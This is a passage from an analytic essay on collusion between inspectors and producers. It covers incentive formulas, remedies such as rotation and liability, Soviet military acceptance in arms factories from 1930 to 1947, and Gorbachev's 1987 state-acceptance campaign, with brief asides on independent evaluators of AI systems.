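Repeat business is the most ordinary of these transfers. Suppose the inspector earns a profit of m a year from a client, and values a dollar next year at δ dollars today. Keeping the client indefinitely is then worth δm/(1 − δ). Let D be the difference between the chance of keeping the client after a pass and the chance after a rejection. The inspector gains from passing a bad product when

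D × δm/(1 − δ) > pL + R

If a client brings the inspector $200,000 in profit a year and δ is 0.9, the client is worth $1.8 million. If a rejection lowers the chance of renewal by 50 percentage points, it costs the inspector $900,000 on average, and with a 20 per cent chance of exposure, L has to be $4.5 million to outweigh that. The $900,000 is less than the possible bribe, but the producer has no illicit payment to hide. It pays an ordinary invoice for an inspection it had to buy anyway, so k is zero, and p may be very low because nobody has made an improper offer.

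*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) notes that this conflict of interest is common, since many firms choose and pay their own auditors. It cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one charging the companies and the other charging investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged the companies plausibly had more business at stake. The comparison cannot prove that any one rating was dishonest, but the pattern is what we would expect from the formula.

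When the inspector and the producer share an output target, the principal creates the problem. If an inspector's superiors judge the inspector by how much the factory delivers, every rejection counts against both the inspector and the producer. R is then negative, and the inspector may pass bad products even if the producer offers nothing, as happened in some Soviet arms factories. Punishing inspectors for false passes helps only if the punishment outweighs the pressure from the same superiors to deliver.

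Later employment is harder to analyse, because the inspector has to trust a promise that no court would enforce. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, study when the promise is credible. In their model, a long-lived firm meets a new regulator in each period and can reward a favourable report with a salary above the market rate. Later regulators can see whether the firm kept its word, and they stop hiding evidence if it ever fails to pay.

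Let u be the chance that the product is unsafe, h the chance that the regulator is able to hide the evidence, and W the extra salary. Breaking the promise saves the firm W once. After that, in every later period, it loses the expected gain from hidden evidence, uhG, minus the premiums it would have paid. The largest premium that it has reason to keep paying is

W = δuhG / (1 − δu(1 − h))

If G is $10 million, one product in five is unsafe, regulators can hide half the evidence, and δ is 0.9, then W is about $990,000. A more patient firm, or one that meets regulators more often, can credibly promise more.

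A secret bribe fails in the same model. Future regulators cannot see whether the firm paid it, so the firm gains nothing by paying after the favourable report, and a regulator paid beforehand has no reason to report favourably. A job works because it is public, and the firm can always claim, perhaps truthfully, that it hired the person for his or her skills. De Chiara and Schwarz cite research showing that American patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms they later joined, and that those patents received fewer citations. They also cite evidence that Moody's analysts with more accurate ratings were more likely to move to the banks whose securities they rated. The prospect of a job can encourage an inspector to show competence as well as leniency, and which effect is stronger seems to depend on what the employer wants.

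Some inspectors depend on the producer for access more than for money. A nonprofit that takes no money from a company may still need its permission to examine the next product, and a harsh report may put that permission at risk. The repeat-business formula still applies if m stands for the yearly value of access. This value could be high for AI evaluators, because a group that studies unreleased models can do little without access to them.

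Finally, the inspector may not notice their own bias. Bazerman and his co-authors, whose work Duflo and colleagues summarise, argued that auditors closely involved in a client's interests are psychologically unable to stay impartial. Such an auditor sincerely interprets ambiguous results in the client's favour. The threat of punishment may then have little effect, because the auditor doesn't think they have done anything wrong. But incentives still matter, since auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully after a reform that changed, among other things, who chose and paid them. An auditor who knows that someone will repeat the measurement may take more care with an ambiguous result.

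### Remedies and objections

The most direct remedy is to reward inspectors for findings, which raises R. This is expensive because the principal usually can't tell honest inspectors from dishonest ones and has to pay them all. If nine inspectors in ten would have rejected the product anyway, nine-tenths of the money is wasted. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) weighs this waste against the deterrence that the principal loses if dishonest auditors take bribes, and treats tolerating some collusion as a real option. That may make sense for a routine product with modest faults, but it is harder to defend when one false pass could cause a disaster.

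A second inspector makes collusion more likely to be exposed. In their 1993 model, Kofman and Lawarree compare an internal auditor, who costs nothing but may collude, with an external auditor, who is expensive but never colludes. A principal with both can rely on the internal auditor for most of the work and use the external one as a check. The first inspector should not know which products the second will examine, or the producer and first inspector will behave well only on those.

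Relying on an external auditor assumes that the auditor is honest. Tirole raised this objection about police forces that investigate other police: "Who will take care of the caretakers?" Two corruptible inspectors are still better than one if the producer has to bribe both, but the advantage is smaller if they belong to the same small profession and would rather not contradict each other.

Even when two inspectors are both honest, the principal has to trade off false passes against false rejections. Laffont (2013), in *Multiregulation and Development*, asks how to organise two decision makers when both kinds of error are possible. Suppose each inspector has an 8 per cent chance of passing a bad product and a 9 per cent chance of rejecting a good one, and their errors are independent. If both have to approve, the false pass rate drops to 0.6 per cent, but the false rejection rate rises to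 17 per cent. If one approval is enough, as when a producer can take a rejected product to another inspector, the false pass rate rises to 15 per cent.

Rotating inspectors reduces the collusion that comes from repeat business, because it ends the relationship before it becomes valuable. Tirole saw this in the French practice of moving senior civil servants between organisations, and in anonymous refereeing at academic journals, where the referee and the author normally meet only once. But rotation also means that an inspector who has just learned how a complicated product works has to leave, and the replacement may miss faults the first inspector would have found. Rotation also does little about the prospect of later employment, since the regulators in De Chiara and Schwarz's model meet the firm only once and the firm still influences them.

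Under random assignment, the producer can no longer choose its inspector, so an inspector cannot win the next contract by writing a lenient report, and D in the formula falls to zero. This works best where many inspectors can do the job. Only a few dozen organisations worldwide test AI systems, and fewer can test for any particular danger, so the draw might often pick the same one. Qualified inspectors may also have worked for the developer before or hope to do so later.

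Assigning inspectors to producers also creates a risk, because a producer that can't dismiss its inspector is easier to exploit. Duflo and colleagues point out that a fixed fee prevents one form of exploitation, since the assigned auditor can't charge a plant whatever it would pay to avoid a bad report.

Leniency gives immunity to whichever party first reports the deal, and is meant to make each side fear that the other will confess. Immunity alone gives little reason to confess, because an inspector who accepted a bribe had already judged it to be worth more than the expected punishment, and would have to give it back. Confession becomes attractive when the risk of punishment rises, for example when an investigation opens and both sides realise that only the first to confess will escape. A cash reward on top of immunity can make confession attractive before then.

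De Chiara and Schwarz explain why measures of this kind miss collusion that involves no explicit agreement. A bribe requires an agreement that somebody can report, but an inspector who has merely noticed where lenient colleagues ended up working has nothing to confess. For such cases they recommend a conditional ban, under which only a regulator who reported evidence against the firm may later work in the industry. This stops the firm from rewarding silence and lets some expertise move to industry. However, the ban is unfair to a regulator who honestly found nothing, and if the firm's own conduct affects safety, it can encourage the firm to invest less in safety so that it can hire regulators more often.

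Liability raises L, but a small inspector can pay damages only up to the value of its assets. Insurance may weaken the effect further if the insurer pays the damages and does not watch the inspector closely. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) studied a principal who cannot commit to auditing and found that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless, even when sanctions on fraud are very stiff.

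A principal can instead place the liability on the producer, which has more to lose. The penalty should be for buying the verdict, because a penalty for the fault itself raises the value of a false pass. If Northgate would lose P if the deal were exposed, its expected gain falls from G to G − pP. With the $3 million testing firm, a 20 per cent chance of exposure and k = 1, the deal stops being profitable when P reaches $44 million. But this penalty again requires a deal that someone can prove, so it would not reach a company that simply gives next year's contract to a more agreeable inspector.

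### Inspectors who reject too much

Most of these remedies make false passes less attractive to inspectors, and some make false rejections more attractive. Suppose the law makes inspectors liable for $25 million, the amount that stopped the bribe in the first example, even for honest mistakes. If an inspector believes a product has a 2 per cent chance of being bad, and false passes come to light 20 per cent of the time, approving it carries an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.2 × $25 million, or $100,000. An inspector who earns the same fee either way would do better to reject it, although 98 per cent of such products are good.

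A harmful product that passed has victims, but the public may never hear about a useful one that was rejected. A principal that wants balanced verdicts has to back-check rejected products as well as passed ones, and hold inspectors to account for both kinds of error. It can also hold inspectors liable only if they depart from an agreed procedure, but this protects an inspector who carefully follows a poor procedure.

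Other inspectors reject good products for money, or threaten to. If a false rejection would cost Northgate $8 million in lost sales, the inspector could, again with k = 1, demand up to $4 million for an honest pass. The threat's credibility depends on what the inspector gains by carrying it out. Laffont and Tirole discuss a similar threat, in which an agency demands payment from consumers and will otherwise hide evidence that would help them. The consumers can safely refuse, because the agency does better by telling the truth when it reports. They note an exception for a supervisor who deals with many subordinates and can build a reputation for carrying out threats. Rewarding the inspector for rejections, a remedy for bribery, creates another exception and can encourage extortion, because the inspector then profits by carrying out its threat.

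Requiring evidence that others can check is a partial defence against extortion. Laffont and Tirole, like De Chiara and Schwarz, assume that the agency cannot forge proof, which removes the simplest form of extortion from both models. An AI inspector would find it difficult to invent a failure if they had to produce the dangerous answers and the requests and settings that led to them. But many judgements about AI systems are less clear-cut, such as whether a company's monitoring is good enough, and an inspector who wanted to be difficult could defend either verdict.

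Tirole expected organisations to respond to collusion with rules that leave supervisors little discretion. An inspector who has to apply a fixed test with a fixed pass mark has little to sell, because the inspector can't choose to be lenient or severe. But a producer who knows the test in advance can prepare for that test alone.

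## Soviet military inspectors in arms factories, 1930 to 1947

Under Stalin, the Soviet army gave its weapons inspectors several of the protections against collusion that economists recommend. It paid them itself, forbade them to take anything from the factories, and let them refuse anything substandard. The inspectors rejected many faulty weapons, but they also accepted tanks they knew were defective and signed for deliveries that had not happened.

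The army needed its own inspectors because it could not buy arms elsewhere. Markevich and Harrison (2006), in *Quality, experience, and monopoly*, used formerly secret files from the army, the arms industry and the Communist Party to study how it dealt with this problem. Planners gave each factory a target in roubles of output at fixed prices, so a factory could most easily save effort by cutting quality where the army would not notice at delivery. Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, cites research that a director who missed the monthly target by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary. A decree of 1933 made managers criminally liable for negligence over quality, but by 1939 it was not being enforced.

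### Factory inspectors who answered to the director

Every Soviet factory had a department of technical control (OTK, its Russian initials). Officially, the factory could deliver only goods that its OTK had passed. This was first-party inspection, and the inspectors themselves had a low opinion of it.

In October 1947 the OTK chiefs of the armament ministry's factories met. One reported that his chief engineer and director settled 99 per cent of disputes in favour of production. When he labelled a batch substandard, the director would order him not to scrap it, and as a subordinate he had to obey. The chiefs also heard about one who, before the war, had refused to approve defective goods without a written instruction. The director gave way, then sacked him two months later. When another chief tried to cable the ministry about pressure from management, the director stopped the cable, saying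 that only he could write to the ministry.

The OTK chiefs wanted to escape the factory director's control, but the ministry above him had its own output target. After the Red Etna factory missed its plan for 1940, a ministry official complained that the OTK had been rejecting everything to be safe. He went through the warehouse himself, labelled goods as serviceable, and reported that the factory had a new OTK chief.

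*Voenpriemka* (Harrison and Simonov, 2000), named after the Russian term for military acceptance, describes a 1938 argument over who should control the OTK. In the defence industry the OTK formally reported to the ministry, although the factory paid its staff. Mikhail Kaganovich, the minister, proposed to put it under the factory director so that nobody could dispute who was to blame for bad goods. The head of the Red Army's engineering administration objected that engineering factories already worked this way, and their managers simply overruled the inspectors. Harrison and Simonov doubt that either arrangement would have made much difference, because factory and ministry both wanted the output. Factory managers had more to fear from an inspector who worked for the customer.

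### The army's own inspectors

The army created the post of military agent, its factory inspector, by a statute of February 1930. Military agents were officers, mostly engineers by training, who worked permanently at the factories with a staff of technicians and testers. They could enter any part of the site by day or night and read any document on technology or production. If goods were substandard, they could stop accepting them and, if necessary, halt production. Managers had no right to interfere with the agents but could appeal to higher authority.

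The defence ministry's inspectorate grew to 20,281 people by 1940, including support staff. An estimate for 1938 is only 2,000 to 3,000, though the two counts may not cover the same people. Even so, the army was clearly investing heavily in inspection. Harrison and Simonov guess that a typical workplace had a team of 30 to 50. During the war the ministry turned down three proposals to merge its separate inspectorates, although a merger would have freed officers for the front.

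By the late 1930s the army also paid its agents well. At one factory in 1947, OTK staff earned about 400 roubles a month with bonuses, the agents' hired employees 600, and the officers up to 2,000. The army thought it normal for acceptance work to fill no more than half of an agent's time. One OTK chief complained that the artillery team at his factory needed 40 minutes for its decisions and could be idle for the rest of the day. In the economists' terms, good pay and an easy schedule gave agents more to lose if anyone exposed a corrupt deal.

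### What the agents refused

At munitions factory 184, the OTK scrapped 2.74 per cent of the 6.6 million shell cases made in the first nine months of 1940. The military agent then scrapped a further 10.5 per cent. If all the scrapped cases were defective, the OTK had caught only about a fifth of the bad ones, and a smaller share if the agent also missed some. These are the most useful of the surviving rejection figures because the OTK and the agent inspected the same goods in turn.

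Rejection rates can differ depending on whether we count guns or presentations. At the Tula gun factory in January and February 1934, workers made 3,000 carbines and presented them for acceptance about 23,000 times, or nearly eight times each. The army accepted only 800 rifles. If those came from the 3,000 carbines, the army's agents rejected 73 per cent of the guns but more than 96 per cent of the presentations.

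At armament factories 74 and 286, the agents refused over 40 per cent of output in 1946 and 1947. That figure comes from the OTK chiefs' meeting, where speakers had grievances against both the agents and their own directors. In March 1938 the agents refused a whole month's output at factory 205 because electric plugs were badly installed, so even a 100 per cent rejection rate could come from one recurring fault.

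Some rejections may have been mistaken. In 1940 the military agent at aircraft factory 126 found up to 80 defects in aircraft that the OTK had passed, yet party auditors criticised both the OTK and the agent for excessive caution. In 1938 a workshop chief at another aircraft factory wrote to the head of the secret police, accusing an agent named Mikhailov of sabotage by scrapping good parts. The ministry's inquiry backed the accusation and added that Mikhailov had links with arrested "enemies of the people", but the ministry wanted someone to blame for the factory's poor work. The director of factory 188 made a similar complaint in 1946, but a review involving the army, the armament ministry and state inspectors found that everything the agents had scrapped was substandard.

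### What the agents accepted

When military agents refused a product, they often just accepted it later. In July 1943, they eventually accepted 99 per cent of the tanks that factories supplied across the tank industry.

| Tank factory 183 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted tanks free of defects | 7% | 14% | 29.4% | 49% |
| Average defects per accepted tank | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
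| Retested tanks, as a share of those accepted | 36% | 13.8% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| Scrapped output, as a share of gross value | No figure | 2.22% | 2.08% | 1.49% |

In 1943, 86 per cent of the tanks that the military agents accepted had at least one known defect, but the agents had sent back fewer than 14 per cent for another test. They knew about the defects because they recorded them when they accepted the tanks. Managers had assembled the tank factory from plants evacuated from five cities, and quality improved as the workers gained experience. Retests fell, probably because the tanks were better, since recorded defects fell too. However, a laxer agent would also have recorded fewer defects.

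Reports from the front suggest that many of the faults mattered. In the summer of 1942, military units reported that one in ten new vehicles from factory 183 needed repair. The factory's military agent believed the units were reporting only a quarter of the defects and putting up with the rest or fixing them at their own expense. In April and May 1943, the army complained to industry 77 times about cracks in tank bodies. Markevich and Harrison also cite a dissertation by Arsenii Ermolov, which attributes 12 per cent of all Soviet tank losses in the war to technical faults.

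Standards were probably lower for clothing and boots. In 1937 party auditors found that at some factories up to half the footwear agents had accepted was substandard. An agent there had to cover four to six factories, sometimes more, and could not check any of them systematically.

At aircraft factory 39, by contrast, the military agents themselves were at fault. Party auditors reported in 1939 that the agents had accepted unfinished aircraft on the basis of written promises from the factory, had not checked the guns, and had silently allowed iron rivets in place of chrome-molybdenum ones. Efimov, the head of air force purchasing, called the people who complained "cry-babies" and threatened to dismiss them. When units began to report accidents, the military agent called the reports "unverified rumours".

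The army virtually never punished agents for accepting bad goods, even when people died. An early statute on the acceptance of artillery goods set no penalty for it because the drafters had not considered that it might happen. But party auditors criticized agents for being too strict, and in 1943 they demanded that agents usually rule on deviations from the standard themselves "so as not to delay products for the front".

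### False reports of deliveries

Agents were even more lenient about dates. Soviet managers who were going to miss a target often reported goods that did not yet exist, a practice known as pripiski, or "add-ons". This usually needed the buyer's help, because the factory reported half-made goods as finished and the buyer had to sign for them without receiving them. The buyer trusted the factory to finish the goods the following month (Harrison 2016, *pripiski (plan fraud)*).

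Tank factory 255 reported on 31 August 1943 that it had met its plan for the month, but it did not finish the August tanks until 15 September. At the end of September, 44 per cent of that month's plan was still outstanding, and the provincial party secretary told the director to complete it by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported 100.3 per cent, but it did not meet the September plan until 15 October. In the meantime it won third prize in a national competition between factories, and the workers, who knew they had not earned it, began to grumble.

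In April 1944 a military agent and the director of an armament factory signed a cable reporting 101.5 per cent fulfilment of the plan. Both knew that the figure included part of May's output. Senior officials in industry and the army had approved the false figure, and the army official defended this as his usual practice when a plan was about to fail. The party's control commission, which investigated breaches of state orders, found many such cases in the arms industry, but military agents had reported only two of them.

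The control commission inspected the inspectors. Markevich (2011), in *How Much Control is Enough?*, found that Stalin had so many agencies monitoring the economy partly because inspectors' loyalty was limited. Even so, punishment for pripiski remained rare. After a secret decree against the practice in July 1946, courts held 160 trials across the whole economy in about nine months, and then new cases dried up.

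To explain why an inspector would refuse thousands of carbines and then sign for tanks that did not exist, Markevich and Harrison first proposed that inspectors saw quality as their main duty to the army and gave way on quantity in exchange for it. *Contracting for Quality under a Dictator* (Harrison and Markevich 2008) later turned this explanation into a bargaining model, which assumes that Stalin can count weapons but cannot reliably judge their quality.

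Suppose the army contracts for 200 good tanks. A poor tank costs the factory 80 per cent as much to make as a good one and is worth 60 per cent as much to the army. The factory delivers 75 good tanks and 125 poor ones, which saves it the cost of 25 good tanks. The total is still 200, so Stalin has no reason to intervene. The delivery is worth as much to the army as 150 good tanks. The army would do no better by cancelling the order and spending the same money on 250 poor tanks elsewhere, so it keeps the contract.

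In this model, both sides would prefer a delivery of 165 good tanks and no poor ones. The army would gain the equivalent of 15 good tanks, and the factory's saving would rise from 25 to 35. But the contract was for 200 tanks, and Stalin would punish a shortfall if he heard of it. The army's agent therefore has to help the factory hide the shortfall from Stalin, but he does so in the army's interest and without deceiving it.

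The assumption about Stalin has some support, because agents found it hard to prove poor quality to anyone else. Markevich and Harrison found only one agent who took managers to court over substandard goods. The court doubted the charges, and the party decided on dismissal instead.

The model fits the size of the shortfalls less well. Most frauds in the arms industry hid delays, typically of a few weeks, and Markevich and Harrison note that these did not build up enough to distort annual totals much. The agents may simply have been giving factories time to finish the work properly. Similar misreporting occurred in wartime Britain, where there was no dictator to deceive. A former official recalled that the ministry in charge of aircraft production counted planes as awaiting flight tests when some had no wings.

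### Pressure on the army's supply officers

A manager who could not persuade the agent could try the agent's superiors. Supply officers at the defence ministry had purchasing targets, which they missed if factories fell short. In March 1938 Kaganovich asked the defence minister, Voroshilov, to accept 200 unfinished aircraft. In 1945 the armament ministry asked the artillery administration to tell an agent to accept weapons greased with uncertified oil. In 1943 an accountant at the tank ministry wanted the army to waive its fines for late deliveries because the fines appeared as losses in the factories' accounts.

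Combat and supply officers in the army had different priorities. Combat officers had to fight with the weapons and cared most about quality, while supply officers shared responsibility for how many were delivered. The conflict appeared within months of the 1930 reform, when Uborevich, a deputy defence minister, alleged that acceptance staff were covering for industry's poor work. He noted that his administrations had recently stopped sending him reports on quality, and ordered them to report monthly.

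The military agents were independent of the factories, but they were still under pressure to accept bad batches because their own side, the army, needed weapons. An agent could refuse one batch, but the army could not go without supplies for long. One of the OTK chiefs who met in 1947 thought that factories could come to terms with the agents, because the agents were also state officials and equally responsible for filling the orders.

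### Bribes and favours

Money and favours also played some part, though the evidence is inconsistent. In 1931 the army was rejecting more than half of all shells and rifle cartridges, and around that time many factories set up incentive funds for the agents. The security police reported in 1933 that these funds usually paid agents by the quantity they passed. The defence ministry banned payments from industry in 1934. In April 1938 Voroshilov forbade agents to accept flats, furniture or cars from the factories, and he told managers to stop asking the ministry to reward them. A new statute repeated the ban in 1939.

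But when Markevich and Harrison searched the files for actual bribes, they found one case. In 1936 Davydov, the director of factory 70, had an urgent order for aerial munitions for Spain and offered the military agent cash to accept substandard ones. The agent reported him. Party investigators found that Davydov had tried to bribe other agents too. He lost his job and his party membership, and his case went to court.

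Markevich and Harrison considered three explanations for this silence. The army may have tolerated bribery while condemning it in decrees, good pay may have kept the agents honest, or the evidence may be in files that remain closed. By 2008 they had decided that the agents were honest and called them loyal. This seems too confident, because bribery cases would be in the records that researchers could not see. The defence ministry had not released the records of its prosecutors and courts martial, and the files of the security police department that covered the arms industry were missing. Harrison and Simonov had concluded earlier that factories could sometimes bribe an agent. They also cited interviews with emigrants about agents who went to prison after the war for covering up defects in tank turrets and submarines.

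Even complete files might not show whether agents were corrupt, because agents depended on the factories for housing, offices and consumer goods, and it was hard to tell a corrupt favour from an officer's normal privileges.

### Why rejections continued

The army kept rejecting goods even after years of dealing with the factories, when each side might have been expected to know what the other would accept. Markevich and Harrison explain that once the two sides had fixed price and quantity on paper, only quality could still be adjusted, and each used rejections to influence it. The army refused goods to show that it was serious about its standards, and the factories put up with some refusals to show that the standards were hard to meet.

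In their model, the army always expects a little more than it got last time, by an amount γ. It rejects a share of the goods equal to β times the gap between what it expected and what it received. The factory would supply some minimum quality if nobody complained, and it raises quality above this minimum by α times the last rejection rate. As long as the two sides do not overreact to each other, they settle at

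rejection rate = β × γ

quality = minimum + α × β × γ

For example, suppose the minimum quality is 60 points. The army expects 10 points more than the factory supplied last time and rejects 2 per cent of the goods for each point of shortfall. The factory adds 2 points to the minimum for every 10 per cent rejected. They settle with the factory supplying 64 points, the army expecting 74, and 20 per cent of the goods rejected every time. If the army expects an extra 20 points, quality rises to 68 and the rejection rate to 40 per cent. If it stops asking for more, rejections stop and quality falls back to 60.

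So a steady rejection rate of 40 per cent need not mean that a factory was in crisis, and in this model the goods are worst when the rate is zero. Markevich and Harrison offer the model as an illustration and do not fit it to data, which would be difficult with such patchy records.

### The evidence and the war

Most of the cases come from files opened because something had gone wrong. Party auditors investigated failures, and OTK chiefs met to discuss their problems. A factory where the agent accepted good rifles without incident was less likely to leave a record. Markevich and Harrison acknowledge that this selection makes their picture heavily critical. No series of rejection rates covers the whole industry, and the table for factory 183 comes from a manuscript history of that factory.

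Soviet weapons also performed well in battle, and by the end of the war they had a deserved reputation for firepower and for withstanding rough use. Agents at the factory did not necessarily check the qualities that made a tank better than its German opponent, and a well-designed tank could still perform well despite a good deal of careless assembly.

It is hard to say how much of this success was due to the inspectors, since arms factories also had first claim on materials and skilled workers. Harrison and Simonov think that military acceptance worked, "but not well", and that it depended on this priority. Not every factory could have priority, and they think this is why the system failed when Gorbachev's government extended it to civilian industry.

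## Soviet state acceptance in civilian factories, 1987

In January 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev's government sent outside inspectors into about 1,500 civilian enterprises. The system, called gospriyomka ("state acceptance"), was part of his campaign to bring Soviet goods up to world standards by the end of the century. Production stalled in the first three months, and workers at a few plants went on strike. Officials then announced that rejections were falling, which could have meant either that the goods were improving or that the inspectors were yielding to pressure.

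Most of the details in this section come from the CIA's *The Soviet Quality Control Campaign*, written in August 1987, which draws mainly on the Soviet press from January to June of that year. Editors in the state-controlled press had reasons to print both success stories and stories about dishonest managers, so the cases show what some factories did to evade the inspectors, but not how many did it.

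### Inspectors from outside the ministry

The factories already had in-house inspectors in the OTK, who depended on the director. The new inspectors worked for Gosstandart, the state committee for standards, and answered neither to the director nor to the ministry above him. They checked goods that the OTK had already passed. Gosstandart had been trying this at 19 engineering enterprises since 1985, and the second check found a good deal of substandard output there.

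The 1,500 enterprises made up only 3 per cent of the country's industrial facilities, but many were flagship factories. Soviet officials said the 1,500 accounted for a fifth of industrial production and 60 per cent of civil machine-building.

The USSR State Committee for Standards (1986) set out how a factory should submit goods and how inspectors should test them and decide whether to accept them. In practice, the inspectors compared each product with its technical documentation and rejected it if it did not match. At some plants, nobody had opened this documentation for ten years.

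Managers and workers both earned a substantial part of their pay in bonuses, which they could lose when inspectors rejected their products. Some factories added their own financial penalties for repeatedly submitting bad goods. A machine-tool plant near Moscow varied the bonus according to whether the goods passed on the first, second or third attempt. At a few light-industry plants in Central Asia, a workshop with too many repeat rejections lost its whole bonus even if it had met its output target.

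The penalties may not have fallen on the right people. A Communist Party journal estimated that workers caused only 20 per cent of quality problems, and that managers caused the rest by how they organised production and quality control. A worker could therefore lose a bonus because of an old machine that only the director could replace.

### The first quarter

Factories were badly prepared. *Заседание Политбюро ЦК КПСС* (1986), a record of the Politburo's meeting on 20 November 1986, shows that it was still telling ministries and enterprises to step up their preparations six weeks before state acceptance began. When the inspectors arrived, they and the workers often lacked even simple measuring instruments.

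The backlog of rejected goods averaged 10 to 20 per cent of total production for January and February. Industrial output in both months was lower than a year before, and severe weather and transport problems in January made the fall worse.

Even good factories struggled with state acceptance. Markosyan, who ran an electrical equipment association in Yerevan, described its experience in an article in JPRS's *Soviet Union EKO* (1988), a US government translation of a Soviet economics journal. The association had received no quality complaints in two years, and at least 60 per cent of its products carried the state's mark for high quality. While preparing for the inspectors, its staff found mistakes in design and production methods that the OTK had ignored for years as trivial. In January 1987 the association met only 85.3 per cent of its plan.

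Workers' earnings fell with output. The head of one work brigade wrote in an open letter to the minister for chemical and petroleum machine-building that average pay had dropped by 30 per cent. Twenty people had retired in two months, and a few dozen had applied for jobs elsewhere. Gorbachev acknowledged in Prague in April that workers at some plants had lost 20 to 30 per cent of their wages, but said they were not complaining.

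The Soviet press reported at least five work stoppages over state acceptance. In March, employees at an instruments plant in Kazakhstan refused to work after none of their truck scales passed inspection, because they thought the inspectors were unfair. Other workers complained about unpaid overtime spent correcting rejected goods. A senior party official told an American diplomat that the party had sent its best political officers to problem enterprises to avert strikes.

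Better weather, overtime and quick repairs to the backlog helped output recover in March. Industrial production grew by 0.6 per cent in the first quarter and 2.4 per cent in the second, compared with a year earlier. But output of several goods that Gorbachev most wanted to improve was still well short of its target for the year.

| Product | Planned growth, 1987 | Actual growth, January to June |
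|---|---|---|
| Automobiles | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Washing machines | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Refrigerators and freezers | 4.1% | −2.0% |
| Tractors | 2.0% | −5.5% |
| Television sets | 4.1% | −10.0% |
| Grain combines | −8.9% | −16.0% |

Some of these shortfalls may not have hurt customers. If inspectors held back only tractors that would have broken down in the fields, farms were better off without them. We would need to know how good the accepted tractors were to tell whether that happened.

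### Why rejections fell

Soviet officials reported that inspectors rejected 20 per cent less in the second quarter than in the first. The drop could reflect a smaller defective share (d in the rejection-rate formula), a lower detection rate (s) or fewer false rejections. Without false rejections, a 20 per cent fall in d or s alone would be enough, as would a fall of about 11 per cent in each.

There is some evidence that products improved. A metals complex in Siberia fitted its furnaces with instruments so that its staff no longer smelted ore by guesswork, and a Ukrainian tractor plant had its engineers build measuring equipment. A Moscow drill plant added a more advanced process, which improved the finish. A ball-bearing plant in Voronezh adopted new, less error-prone production methods.

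Inspectors also helped find the causes of faults. This probably began when managers and workers wanted to know why their goods had failed, and *Pravda*, the party newspaper, later called it the inspectors' main task. One inspector said workers now came to ask what was wrong, whereas before the inspectors had to run after them. Markosyan also thought inspectors and factory specialists could trace defects to their source if both sides were interested. However, an inspector who has advised on a repair may be reluctant to reject the result.

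New instruments may also have reduced false rejections. Inspectors without proper equipment in January could easily have rejected some good products, and the Kazakh workers may have been right about their scales.

But the improvements had limits. The prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, said in June that industry was replacing its equipment at only half the necessary speed. The CIA noted that goods had often improved more in appearance than in other respects, and appearance is the easiest thing to check at the factory gate. Antonov, a deputy director at a Leningrad association, explained in the same journal as Markosyan how hard it was to check reliability. The standard for some electronic components allowed one failure per billion hours of operation. To test that in three months, with one failure allowed, a factory would have needed to test a million components and then throw them all away,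 and the result would have had only about 60 per cent confidence.

The evidence for laxer inspection is also substantial. An audit of textile-machinery enterprises in Tashkent found that inspectors had passed obviously substandard equipment in March. In April an editorial in *Izvestiya*, the government newspaper, complained that the inspectors "now lack boldness". Workers and managers put heavy pressure on them, and the CIA listed threats and bribes among the reasons rejections fell. The evidence of bribery is indirect. The analysts inferred it from Soviet press reports that some inspectors had lost their posts because of "poor moral standards", a phrase that could cover other misconduct.

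A factory's recorded quality could change a great deal depending on whether outside inspectors were present, even when its goods stayed the same. Nikitin, who ran a Gosstandart centre near Moscow, gives an example in an article translated in JPRS's *Soviet Union Economic Affairs* (1988). At the Zaraysk footwear factory, the share of shoes graded first class dropped sharply whenever his inspectors worked alongside the factory's own. When they left, almost all the shoes were graded first class again. The case does not show that gospriyomka inspectors were lax, because the factory was under an older and less intensive form of state inspection.

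The timing of the leniency makes the fall harder to explain. According to the press, inspectors relaxed their standards most noticeably in March, when factories were rushing to meet their quarterly targets. But leniency in March would have reduced the first-quarter figure and made the later fall look smaller. Leniency could explain the fall only if it continued into the spring or spread. Some of it did continue, because several factories obtained exemptions in March that lasted for months.

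The CIA concluded that the two sides had reached an unspoken compromise on quality, but it could not tell whether Moscow had quietly eased its demands or opponents had forced it to. Relaxed standards probably account for a good part of the fall, since exemptions take effect at once, while new production lines take months to install. Measuring how much would require back-checks on goods accepted in both quarters, but the Tashkent audit covered only one branch of industry in one city.

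### Ways round the inspector

Some factories bypassed the inspectors. Three metallurgical combines in Ukraine shipped tens of thousands of tonnes of substandard products between January and May without submitting them for acceptance. In Latvia, workshops took back bicycles and mopeds that had failed inspection in March, supposedly for repair, but sent them straight to the shops, and the factory counted them in its output for the quarter. In April, managers at four or more factories called workers back after the inspectors had gone home, then delivered what they made before anyone could check it.

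This kind of evasion can lower the rejection rate even if every inspector remains strict. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 products are defective, and an inspector who catches 75 per cent of those rejects 15 per cent of the total. If the factory picks out 48 of the defective products and ships them at night, the inspector sees 952 products and rejects 114, or 12 per cent. The rejection rate has fallen by a fifth, but customers now receive 86 defective products instead of 50. In the formula, d has fallen because the factory kept some of its defective products away from the inspector.

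Other factories forged approvals. The director of a machine-building plant took state acceptance stamps that inspectors had issued for earlier goods and attached them to rejected consignments. Offenders often went unpunished. Managers could face criminal charges for releasing bad goods repeatedly or on a large scale, but a justice official said that no law dealt with managers who evaded the inspection itself.

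Some managers obstructed the inspectors. One enterprise delayed its quality checks until after dark, when defects were harder to see. A machine-tool factory in Ukraine hid the specifications, so the inspectors had nothing to compare the products with. At another plant, staff sent the same defective industrial scales back to an inspector four times in one day until he passed them. The scales had the same fault each time and passed because he lost patience, whereas a resubmitted batch can pass by chance if the inspector draws a new sample.

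The remaining methods changed the rules, often with official approval:

- The Vitebsk television factory persuaded its inspectors to set a formal limit on the number and types of defects they would flag.
- An instrument plant near Moscow obtained more than 40 "temporary" changes to its technical documentation by early June, which in effect let it go on making substandard goods.
- Senior officials in Lithuania agreed with Gosstandart that factories there could depart from the standards for bicycles and motorcycles.
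- A Kazakh instrument plant won a five-month exemption from the new rules because its problems were piling up.
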